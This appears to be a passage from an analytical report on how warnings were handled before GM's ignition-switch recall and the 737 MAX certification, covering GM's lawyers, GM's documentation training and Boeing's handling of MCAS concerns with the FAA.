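DeGiorgio testified that GM had not authorized the change, although he had signed the documents that authorized it. He later testified that he had not remembered signing them until he saw the order in early 2014. Insurance Journal reported that Valukas's team concluded "there is no question" that he knew in 2006 that he was approving a change. That finding doesn't establish what he remembered seven years later, and Furman saw no evidence that DeGiorgio had knowingly lied.

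GM and King & Spalding hired a consultant, Subbaiah Malladi, to investigate the change, but they could not work out who at GM had approved it. They eventually concluded, wrongly, that the supplier, Delphi, had initiated it.

On July 22, King & Spalding sent GM a revised evaluation that described the history of the 2005 engineering inquiry and recommended settling because of the evidence about the switch. The court blacked out key passages of both Melton evaluations in the public version of Furman's ruling, so readers can't tell from it how bluntly the firm warned GM about the danger of a trial. GM also had other reasons to want the case over. The family had asked the court in June to penalize GM for its handling of documents, and their lawyers were about to question another engineer, Jim Federico. GM settled on September 9, before the court ruled on the penalties or Federico testified.

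The settlement ended the dispute with the Meltons but did nothing for other owners. The first recall came almost five months later.

### Were the lawyers slow, or were they hiding something?

The employees GM dismissed after the Valukas report included a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA. Valukas faulted the lawyers for failing to bring "a sense of urgency" to the investigation, and Barra said they "didn't take responsibility; didn't act with any sense of urgency". W. Bradley Wendel, a legal scholar, quoted both criticisms in his review of the report for the online journal Jotwell (2015). He also wrote that some of the lawyers had asked why GM had not ordered a recall, and were told that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the issue and doing everything they could.

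Slavitt thought the criticism partly unfair. A run of claims can look like a clear pattern to someone who already knows which part was defective. As an illustration, he made up a table in which yearly claims over an ignition lock rose from 3 to 12, alongside larger numbers of claims over other components, most of which were also rising. A lawyer looking at the whole table would have no obvious reason to pick out the ignition lock. Slavitt said Valukas had not done the statistical work needed to show that GM's lawyers could have detected a trend.

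He also had an answer to the punitive damages warnings. Outside lawyers are cautious and describe a serious risk of losing in almost every case, and they mention punitive damages if the other side asks for them. In-house lawyers learn to discount such warnings.

Both points are weaker because the lawyers had more than totals to look at. The evaluations gave them a possible cause, and in the Sullivan case King & Spalding described the same sensing anomaly as it had nine months earlier in the Chansuthus case. The lawyers did not need statistics to notice that, and they did not have to decide whether the theory was correct. Slavitt himself accepted that they could have passed adverse expert findings from lawsuits to GM's technical staff, and he recommended that companies document how such information reaches their safety engineers.

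His account of why junior lawyers stay within the chain of command is more persuasive. They do not want to raise a false alarm, and once they have told a committee, they may reasonably feel they have done their duty. One junior lawyer at GM raised the possibility of a recall, was told that engineers were working on it, and got the "vibe" that the legal staff had done all they could.

But not all the lawyers were junior. Wendel described them as highly experienced and trusted by senior managers, and said that some ran committees that made recall decisions. According to Claims Journal's *Plaintiff Lawyers Review GM Report Looking to Bolster Negligence Suits* (2014), the Valukas report called William Kemp, an in-house lawyer, GM's most "trusted safety lawyer" and said that he knew of the emerging switch problem. A lawyer so trusted had less to fear from telling the general counsel than a junior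 one did.

Wendel thought the GM lawyers might have confused two roles. A lawyer defending a lawsuit tries to get the client the best result in that case, which may well be a quiet settlement. A lawyer advising a company also has to consider what the case reveals about its product. The GM lawyers handled the Chansuthus and Sullivan claims competently as litigators, but as advisers they still had much more to do after GM paid.

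According to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*, the Melton family's lawyers said after a later settlement that documents GM had handed over showed a cover-up, contradicting Valukas's finding of "incompetence and neglect". The lawyers had an interest in that conclusion, but they had also worked through the evidence in the case that exposed the changed switch.

Furman's ruling addresses part of the accusation. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of court, but not advice that a client obtains to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Furman accepted that there was probable cause to believe GM had committed a crime or fraud, because GM had by then consented to the criminal charge of concealing the defect from its regulator. But the people suing GM also had to show that its communications with King & Spalding were intended to further the crime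 or fraud, and he found no evidence of that.

Furman had most of the correspondence, since GM had voluntarily released it. In it, the lawyers discussed only the danger of losing and of large punitive awards. They did not appear to mention NHTSA, the law on reporting defects, or the risk that a verdict would lead to a recall. The advice to settle came from King & Spalding, and there was no sign that anyone at GM was desperate for a settlement. The word "bombshell" in a private message suggested that the lawyers had not known about the changed switch. Furman contrasted this with litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in which a court had found evidence that, with lawyers' knowledge, a defense expert had committed perjury and documents had been destroyed or withheld.

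The ruling does not clear GM. Furman thought GM and its lawyers might have defined relevance too narrowly in the Melton case, and that the confidential settlements might have contributed to the delay in warning the public. He left open the possibility that some people at GM had deliberately hidden the defect and that the settlements had helped them. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either side's, which is that the lawyers gave ordinary advice about lawsuits, and that this advice could still help keep a dangerous car on the road.

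### The duty to report upward

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13 covers lawyers who work for an organization. Their client is the organization, not the managers they deal with. If a lawyer knows that someone in the organization is breaking a legal duty to it, or breaking the law in a way that could make it responsible, and that substantial injury to the organization is likely, the lawyer must act in the organization's best interest. Normally this means referring the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the highest one, which in a company is usually the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law, the lawyer may in some circumstances tell outsiders. The model rule binds lawyers only in the form their state has adopted.

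The likely injury to GM is easy to establish, since King & Spalding had warned of punitive damages in 2010. A violation of law is harder to establish, because a carmaker's duty to notify NHTSA depends on its own finding of a safety defect, and in 2010 GM's engineers still could not explain the airbag failures. Slavitt doubted that the safety issues clearly broke any law before about 2011. A lawyer who read the Chansuthus evaluation had good reason to ask more questions, but probably did not yet know of a violation.

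The case for a duty is much stronger from the spring of 2012, when some GM lawyers knew about the connection between the switch and the airbags. A lawyer who knew of the defect and knew that GM was not reporting it would have had to consider going over the heads of the engineers and, if they did nothing, of the legal department's own managers. The rule requires actual knowledge, not just that the lawyer ought to have known, although a court or disciplinary board can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

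The King & Spalding correspondence does not mention NHTSA, which helped persuade Furman that the lawyers were not plotting to evade the reporting law. It also suggests that, while advising on crashes that might involve a defect, they did not discuss in writing whether GM had to report it. A rule that applies only when a lawyer knows of a violation is easy to miss if nobody asks whether there is one. The people suing GM accused King & Spalding of breaking other professional rules, those against assisting a client's crime or fraud and those on when a lawyer must withdraw. Furman did not decide whether the firm had broken them.

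GM's internal policy had a similar limitation. According to Slavitt, the written procedure that Valukas cited told lawyers to escalate breaches of federal, state or local law. Valukas relied on interviews for the view that the duty extended to safety issues. A former general counsel said lawyers were supposed to take a safety issue to a particular contact, who would raise it with the engineers. In the switch case, this would have returned the warning to people who already had it, and it might still not have reached Millikin.

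### The general counsel before the Senate

Millikin testified before a Senate subcommittee on July 17, 2014, alongside Barra and Valukas. The subcommittee's chairman, Claire McCaskill, praised Barra in her opening statement but asked how Millikin could have kept his job. *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), the hearing record from the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, shows that she planned to ask what he had known, why he had not known more, and what direction he had given his department. In her view, GM's habit of playing "whack-a-mole to minimize liability in individual lawsuits" had killed customers.

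GM answered the first question by saying that Millikin had not known in time. In a statement carried by DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, GM's chairman, Theodore Solso, said that the Valukas report confirmed this. Ignorance is a defense against a charge of concealment, but it is a weak answer to McCaskill's question about direction, because a general counsel can decide which cases his staff must bring to him, whatever they cost to settle.

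Slavitt sympathized with the in-house lawyers but thought Valukas might have been too lenient with their superiors. He argued that senior lawyers had not made escalation a routine part of the job, and that they and the general counsel had become "functionally isolated" from the people working for them. He acknowledged that they had been busy with the recession and the bankruptcies of GM and Delphi. That excuse is weaker for the Chansuthus evaluation, which arrived in November 2010, more than a year after GM came out of bankruptcy in July 2009 and two weeks before the company returned to the stock market.

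The board was reorganizing its oversight of risk in the same months. In August 2010 it created a Finance and Risk Committee, whose duties included reviewing how information about risks moved up through the company. At an October meeting the committee heard that GM had lacked "a consistent and structured approach" to important risks, and GM appointed a chief risk officer in November. Yet Valukas found that the board's system did not require the legal department to report serious defects to the board. Glasscock recounted that the litigation reports directors received did not mention the switch or the airbags.

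The shareholders argued that the directors should pay for this failure of oversight. Glasscock dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith, which Delaware law required for personal liability. On appeal, the shareholders' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2015) quoted Solso's admission that "we should have known earlier". The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016) upheld Glasscock's decision.

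## Did fear of lawsuits change what GM employees wrote down?

On January 31, 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. Much of it covered past recalls and the testing that might have prevented them. The last part, headed "Documentation Guidelines", was about how to write. NHTSA attached the slides as Exhibit B to the consent order that GM signed in May 2014. The twelve slides in the writing section (pages 33 to 44) are the most direct evidence in either the GM or the Boeing case that fear of outside scrutiny, including lawsuits, shaped how a company wanted its employees to describe danger.

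### The words on the list

GM told its engineers to keep speculation, opinion and emotional language out of reports and presentations, and gave them a list of words to avoid. The list included "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "failure" and "problem", which are hard to avoid when warning a manager about a faulty part. GM suggested replacements for some of these ordinary words. The list also included lurid terms that engineers don't need, such as "deathtrap", "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus".

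| Word to avoid | GM's replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |

GM wanted the same restraint from employees who drove company cars and commented on them in a survey. A study of ten weeks of their safety comments had found that 34 percent contained "inappropriate language", such as opinions and subjective remarks. GM's examples of unhelpful comments included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" and "Dangerous ... almost caused accident". It preferred a driver's report that the windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds, quit for seven or eight minutes, and then did the same again.

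The wiper report is better than most of the others because an engineer can try to reproduce the fault from it. "Broke and separated 10 mm" also gives more information than "failed". But the driver who had almost crashed was also reporting a fact that an investigator would want to know.

GM's replacement for "defect", "does not perform to design", is harder to defend as more accurate, because a part can perform exactly as designed and still be dangerous if the design is bad. A finding of a safety defect also legally obliged GM to notify NHTSA, and both "safety" and "defect" were on GM's list of words to avoid. Avoiding them did not remove the duty, but it made it easier for a reader to miss that the duty might apply.

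GM did not follow its own advice. Earlier in the same session, it listed "Not recognizing buds of problems" among the recurring reasons for recalls.

### The readers GM had in mind

GM told the engineers that there "really aren't any secrets in this company", so they should ask themselves how they would react to seeing their words in a major newspaper or on television. It warned that outsiders could take a phrase out of context and make it seem much worse than the writer intended. GM thought this especially likely with email, where people might describe a serious safety risk in a casual tone.

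One slide reproduced newspaper headlines about recalls, including one about Ford dismissing a call to fix a latch. The next slide quoted documents from two rival carmakers. In the first, a DaimlerChrysler manager warned that a survey NHTSA wanted might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". Lawyers suing the company later introduced his memo at trial.

A Ford engineer wrote the other document in 2000, recommending a campaign to repair certain vehicles with painted handles. His sentence contains no speculation or emotional language. GM quoted it under the heading "State only the Facts" without explaining whether it was an example to follow or to avoid. An example to avoid seems more likely, given the DaimlerChrysler memo beside it and the headline before it. If so, GM was concerned about more than emotional language, since a calm written recommendation to fix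 cars can also hurt a company in court if it ignores the recommendation.

The slides therefore reflect fear of bad publicity, civil lawsuits and the regulator. They contain no instruction to hide a defect. GM told the engineers to make sure any product risk they identified was "addressed and closed out". It also posted the writing guidelines on the Product Investigations website, where the people who most needed to write plainly about safety could easily find them.

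### Meetings without notes

Some GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to, according to passages of his report quoted by Aerossurance. The team found no evidence of an order against note-taking. Valukas wrote that the supposed instruction had become an "urban myth" that employees followed and passed on over the years, as *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) recounts.

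A belief of this kind can work as well as an order, and in some ways better, because it has no author who can be asked to justify it and no stated limits. A written rule might cover only meetings at which lawyers give advice. A new engineer who sees nobody else taking notes will conclude that there is a rule against it, and by not taking notes either will help convince the next newcomer. The lawyers could have corrected the belief only if they knew about it and wanted to.

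GM employees may have had some reason to think that company lawyers disliked notes. Two former GM officials said that the lawyers checked some employees' emails every year for material that could be used as evidence in lawsuits, Vlasic reported in *GM lawyers hid fatal flaw, from critics and one another*. The checks were part of a larger program meant mainly to reduce stored data, a common practice, and GM declined to comment on it. Anyone who knew about the checks could easily have concluded that the lawyers disliked notes too. Richard Zitrin, a professor of legal ethics, told Vlasic that a ban on note-taking was not standard practice in corporate law offices.

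Valukas found that many meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they discussed and decided. This helps explain why he could not identify who made the decisions about the switch.

The missing records also limit what Valukas could rule out. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in June 2014 that he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld what they considered safety information about the Cobalt. He had good support for this, including about 350 interviews and the legal department's emails. But for meetings where nobody took notes, the finding depends on the memory and honesty of the people who attended.

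### Why "stall" disappeared from the 2005 bulletin

GM employees were avoiding the word "stall" more than two years before the training session. The quality manager who drafted the December 2005 bulletin about the Cobalt's key wrote that the cars could "stall", but staff in Product Investigations removed the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The version GM sent to dealers and NHTSA referred to the "potential for the driver to inadvertently turn off the ignition".

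The manager told Valukas's team that "stall" was a "hot" word. GM generally kept it out of bulletins because it might raise a safety concern, which would suggest that GM should recall the car instead. Others at GM confirmed this and said the word might attract NHTSA's attention. Their explanation was about the regulator and a possible recall, not lawsuits. It fits Valukas's remark to the House subcommittee that GM needed to treat NHTSA as a partner, not as "somebody to be held at bay".

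This edit did not make the bulletin more accurate, because "stall" correctly described what the car did. The word was not on GM's 2008 list of words to avoid, and GM had used it in the title of its first notice to dealers about the fault, in February 2005. Valukas described that notice as a communication to dealers, whereas the December bulletin also went to NHTSA, so the wording differs as one would expect if employees were worried about the regulator.

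It is less clear what the people who removed the word believed. They may have thought the stalls were harmless and feared that NHTSA would overreact, or they may have known that stalling was dangerous and wanted to avoid a recall. The Center for Auto Safety's evidence that senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect in 2004 makes the first explanation less likely.

The distinction matters because Valukas said at the hearing that a cover-up required a person to understand that the information concerned safety and to conceal it deliberately. By that definition, removing the word because one thinks it misleading is not a cover-up. Either way, NHTSA received a bulletin without the word most likely to make its staff look into the matter themselves.

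It is hard to measure how much leaving out the word "stall" hindered people who later searched the records. A mechanic or NHTSA analyst who searched for bulletins containing "stall" would have missed this one. Anyone who did find it still had to work out that turning off the ignition at speed meant losing the engine and power steering. But GM's investigators could find stall reports in other records in 2012, and the Melton family's lawyers knew about the bulletin. The omission probably hindered outsiders looking for a pattern across many cars more than it hindered GM's own engineers.

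### Would blunter writing have brought an earlier recall?

The training came too late to explain GM's main engineering mistakes. By January 2008, DeGiorgio had already approved the weak switch and its replacement, and the committees had rejected repairs to the cars. The edit to the 2005 bulletin shows that GM employees wrote guardedly before the training. But guarded writing cannot explain why engineers mistakenly believed the airbags would still work, because that mistake came from misunderstanding how the car's systems were connected.

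In later years, GM also had the connection between the key's position and the airbags in writing. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), then acting head of NHTSA, said that a supplier had sent GM a report as early as 2009 with a diagram that clearly showed the Cobalt's airbags needed the key to be in "run". The wording of GM's own documents cannot explain why the company failed to use that report.

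One email suggests that blunter wording might not have helped. In 2005 a GM employee was driving a 2006 Chevrolet Impala home from work at 45 miles an hour when she hit a pothole and the car shut off, forcing the driver behind to swerve around her. That October she wrote in an email that this was "a serious safety problem", predicted a "big recall" and suggested a switch with a stronger detent. GM had not yet put "serious", "safety" and "problem" on its list of words to avoid, so she was free to use all three. They made no difference, and GM did not recall the Impala until June 2014.

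The other email dates from September 2012, four years after the training. In it, a GM engineer investigating the Cobalt explained that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that in this position "the airbags will not deploy". The sentences Friedman quoted state the danger clearly and contain none of the discouraged words. GM still took more than 16 months to order a recall.

These two emails count against the idea that GM's ban on certain words kept it from ordering a recall. But two emails are a small sample, and because both are warnings that someone wrote down, they cannot show how many others employees toned down or kept to themselves.

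Friedman said only that the training "could have compounded" GM's problems, because engineers and investigators need words such as "defect" and "dangerous" to communicate a suspicion clearly up the chain. This is the best argument against the slides. A senior manager cannot read every report closely and has to decide which ones to open first. If engineers describe both a squeaking door and a failing airbag as a "condition", the manager has less information for that decision. The label mattered even more at GM because it also determined whether cost could count against a repair.

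One of Barra's predecessors as chief executive learned of the stalls from a 2009 presentation, CNNMoney reported, but the presentation dealt only with reducing warranty costs and did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths. The training may have encouraged this kind of omission. A simpler explanation is that the staff still thought of the stalls as a warranty matter and had no safety concerns to hide.

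ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* summarizes a Washington Post article arguing that GM's labels hindered the critical thinking needed to deal with real problems. "Customer convenience" fits that argument well, but it was the engineers' own classification of the stalls, and they were using it years before the training.

Some employees also kept quiet for reasons unrelated to the law. Steven Oakley, a GM employee, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed his predecessor had been forced out for doing so. Neither protecting the company's documents from lawyers and journalists nor allowing employees to write "defect" would have eased that fear.

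### The statements GM had to disavow

Paragraph 20 of the consent order addressed the slides. It recorded that GM had begun to improve its training on documentation and to encourage employees to discuss safety issues, including defects and their consequences. It also required the new training to "expressly disavow" statements that diluted the safety message, like some of those on pages 33 to 44 of Exhibit B.

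The order did not identify those statements. GM could presumably still advise engineers to give measurements and stick to facts, while telling them they were free to write "defect" or "safety". Most of the order's obligations lasted three years, and GM had completed that term by June 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017). The commitment in paragraph 20 continues after the three-year term.

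The order does not mention employees' belief that lawyers disliked notes. Better training on documentation could address this belief, but GM would first have to tell them that it had never issued a rule against taking notes.

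## How did warnings about the 737 MAX stop before it was certified?

In November 2012, more than four years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a Boeing engineer wrote in an email that a test pilot had found a simulated MCAS failure "catastrophic". Other engineers copied the finding into several internal documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it, and the program's chief engineer said he hadn't known about the test when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS.

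### The price of simulator training

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch, so it updated the existing 737. Airlines that already flew the previous generation could move their pilots to the new one with little extra training, as long as the two aircraft were similar enough.

The FAA decides how much training pilots need for such a switch. It uses five levels, from A, which involves only reading, to E. At Level B, pilots can take a computer course instead of using a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective" of the program.

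Boeing had a financial stake in that objective. In a contract signed in December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the committee estimated that the discount could cost Boeing between $200 million and, if Southwest took up every option, nearly $400 million.

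Boeing also told customers in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX, although the FAA was still questioning this. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours.

In February 2015, the 737's chief technical pilot warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were not enough simulators. Mark Forkner held that post when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. That month, he wrote to colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose such a requirement.

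The program was also under pressure to save time and work. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting thousands more from flight-test support and an engineering simulator. Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule.

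These facts mean that a new feature could become a commercial problem for Boeing as soon as pilots might need to practise using it. They don't prove that anyone at the company thought MCAS was dangerous and accepted the danger to save money.

### The ten-second test

One of the handling problems that led to MCAS appeared in an FAA-required test in which pilots fly a tight, high-speed turn with the nose high. As the 737 MAX's pilots pulled back on the control column, they felt its resistance slacken, but FAA rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it chose software.

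In 2012, the engineers used a flight simulator to test what would happen if the software moved the stabilizer at the wrong time. According to the committee, the test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond to such a failure within four seconds. According to Boeing's hazard assessment, the result was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

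The assessment's wording leaves some doubt about what the test measured. The phrase "slow reaction time scenario" could mean that the failure confused an experienced test pilot for ten seconds, as the committee believed, in which case Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. It could also mean that the engineers deliberately tested a late response to see what would happen. Boeing would then have learned only that a slow pilot could lose the aircraft, but that was still a strong reason to find out how quickly ordinary pilots would respond. The test also used the original MCAS, before Boeing gave it more power at low speeds.

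Boeing's engineers recorded the finding in at least six versions of the MCAS requirements document, dated from July 2015 to June 2018. Four of them were written before the aircraft was certified. The committee took the repetition as proof that Boeing understood how important the finding was. But engineers revising a long technical document often carry old text forward, and readers may notice a repeated sentence less with each version.

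Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing any of these documents with the FAA and that it had not been required to. The House report accepts that no rule required it, but calls the omission "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argues for a rule. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's announcement of the report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists the test under the heading "Culture of Concealment" and does not mention that no rule required Boeing to share the documents.

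### Safety features that Boeing left out

A week after the email about the test, Boeing engineers were considering a cockpit indicator for MCAS. They later dropped the idea and used the existing warning light for the speed trim system, another automatic function on the 737. The indicator they considered in 2012 would only have shown pilots that MCAS had failed to activate. In both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have, so this indicator would probably not have helped. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that a display showing each time MCAS engaged would have given pilots key information.

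In February 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed a different addition, called synthetic airspeed, in which a computer calculates how fast the aircraft should be going to check the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers rejected the proposal because of the cost and because it might have jeopardized the goal of avoiding simulator training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure does not name the engineer in its account of the refusal. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, described rejected safety features in an ethics complaint, and newspapers reported on a Boeing whistleblower's complaint of this kind in October 2019, after both crashes. Hindsight could have influenced a complaint made public that late, but the committee also had internal emails from February 2013 that show synthetic airspeed came up at the time.

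This proposal got further than most of the warnings about MCAS, since it reached managers who could have approved it. They rejected it over cost and training, which makes it the clearest case of commercial pressure defeating a safety proposal before certification. However, synthetic airspeed might not have prevented the crashes. It could have helped expose false readings, but Boeing would still have had to design MCAS to use that information.

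Boeing also left out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide what to deal with first when several warnings sound at once. New airliner types have commonly had one since 1982, and the 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. In this case the FAA knew what was missing, but it granted an exception after Boeing argued that the system would be impractical and expensive to install.

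### How Boeing chose to describe MCAS

By early May 2013, Boeing employees had recognized that MCAS might require more than Level B pilot training. They discussed the problem at a meeting. According to the minutes, summarized in a June 7 email, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The participants decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. A Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that this employee told the FAA about it.

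In a letter of September 3, 2020, one of Boeing's lawyers disputed the committee's account of the meeting, writing that the participants had agreed "on keeping MCAS nomenclature" and had simply continued to call the system by its name. The committee replied in a footnote that the letter left out the rest of the record, including the decision on what to tell people outside Boeing. The committee's argument is stronger because the omitted material is the important part of the record.

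The minutes give only a commercial reason for choosing this description. An engineer could still defend it on technical grounds, since Boeing was already tying MCAS's failure warning to the speed trim system. The FAA also knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing later used the name in an email to the agency. But the plan affected how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. The system for delegating certification work was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to manufacturers and keep the FAA involved in new ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that MCAS was a new feature that the agency should have examined closely.

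GM's label "customer convenience" had a similar effect, but the engineers who chose it seem mostly to have believed it. The Boeing participants wrote down what they hoped to avoid by choosing their label. They were concerned about certification, training and cost. The quoted minutes don't mention lawsuits.

### A question about one sensor

On December 17, 2015, another employee doing certification work asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with that flaw. The House report says colleagues did not investigate such concerns thoroughly enough and sometimes dismissed them.

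The committee was inconsistent about whether this design broke the rules. In a fact sheet dated September 28, 2020, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) stated that relying on one sensor contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Less than two weeks earlier, its staff's report had called the 737 MAX "a compliant airplane" and cited that compliance as evidence that the regulations were flawed. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, the employee had found a serious weakness that the regulations did not require anyone to fix.

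### More power at low speeds

In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful by letting it move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Boeing did this to meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wings lose lift. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign on March 30.

A few hours later, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual. (One footnote in the House report dates his email to March 3, but the main text and other footnotes give March 30.) The FAA agreed, which helps explain why most pilots did not know about the system. The officials who agreed were in the group that set training requirements, and they did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's failure to tell them later figured in a federal fraud charge against the company.

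The committee could not establish that the two actions were coordinated, though the timing looks suspicious. Forkner may have made the request without knowing what the program's leaders had approved that day. Even so, once the redesign was settled, Boeing had to make sure the people deciding on pilot training knew about it.

Boeing also failed to update its certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. Test pilots in a third FAA office had learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the oversight office or the office responsible for training. Boeing's failure to disclose the redesign was therefore only part of the reason those two offices did not know about it.

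In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed after the system was redesigned. It also acknowledged that before certification it had not run simulator tests of combinations of failures that could trigger MCAS by mistake, or of how their combined effects in the cockpit would affect pilots. Boeing had considered one such combination, the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by false readings from the other. It judged this too improbable to analyze, even though it had rated a delayed response to it "potentially catastrophic".

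### What happened after a test flight in June 2016

On a test flight in June 2016, the new MCAS kept working against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. Pilots trim an aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

On June 15 an employee who did certification work for the FAA questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Early that afternoon he also raised the danger of false data from the angle-of-attack sensor. The committee cites a reply sent 42 minutes later as an example of colleagues discounting his concerns. Boeing's test pilots were particularly dismissive. On June 22 Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". It made minor adjustments to MCAS and did not share the concerns with the FAA.

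Another engineer asked on June 16 whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Four days later, a colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and eventually end up in "a large mistrim". That meant the stabilizer could move so far out of position that the aircraft became hard to control.

In one sentence, the colleague described what would later happen to both crews and denied that it was a safety matter. This is strong evidence that the colleague did not recognize the danger, because someone trying to hide a hazard would be unlikely to have written it down so clearly. The reply makes more sense if the colleague assumed, as Boeing generally did, that pilots would correct a malfunction long before the stabilizer moved that far. The ten-second test was a reason to doubt that assumption, but the quoted emails do not show whether anyone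 in the discussion remembered the test.

Both questions went to colleagues who could explain them away but apparently could not order a redesign, so neither counts as escalation. The employee doing certification work could also have raised his question with the FAA, which he was supposed to represent.

### Working for Boeing and for the FAA

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new airliner, so by law it can delegate some of the work. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives, employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. They checked whether Boeing's designs met FAA requirements, but Boeing paid them, supervised them and could affect their careers.

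The FAA made this long-standing conflict of interest harder to manage when it introduced a new form of delegation in 2005. Under the older system, the FAA appointed each representative, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives. Its managers and advisers handled most communication between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists too many inquiries. Representatives could contact the agency directly only on narrow technical points. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this arrangement prevented the "free communication" of concerns.

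The FAA's Boeing office was also small. The review counted 45 employees there, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. (The Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42 employees and 23 engineers.) In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself but later delegated that too.

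The committee traced several pieces of information about MCAS to authorized representatives.

| Subject | Representatives who knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, 2013 | One, who agreed to it | No evidence that the representative reported it |
| Ten-second test, in documents from 2015 to 2018 | At least four | No record that Boeing shared the documents |
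| Reliance on one sensor, December 2015 | One, who asked about it | Neither Boeing nor the representative reported the concern |
| Repeated activation and false sensor data, June 2016 | One, who questioned both | Neither Boeing nor the representative reported the concern |

Another representative knew in 2017 that a warning light was not working on most of the fleet and did not tell the FAA.

The committee concluded that these employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests. That criticism is fair to the representative who agreed to the 2013 plan, but less fair to those who questioned the design, because they identified real problems and raised them at Boeing. No specific rule required them to tell the FAA, and the company's procedures discouraged direct contact. A representative whose colleagues had explained a concern away would also have needed unusual confidence to take it to the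 regulator.

At least one representative doubted that the arrangement was working. In a February 2016 email, the representative complained that some groups at Boeing gave the FAA detailed test plans while others gave none. As a result, the representative wrote, there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)", and he or she called this a "crisis in confidence". The email concerned the whole approval process, but within weeks the redesign of MCAS provided an example of the problem.

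### The survey on undue pressure

In a survey dated November 2016, near the end of the certification work, Boeing asked its authorized representatives about pressure. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says in one place that the first figure counts representatives who "perceived" undue pressure, in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, and in a third that they "had experienced" it. The first two descriptions do not support the third, stronger claim. The percentages also apply only to the people who answered, not to all 1,500 representatives. The survey covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it cannot show that pressure silenced any of the people who knew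 about MCAS.

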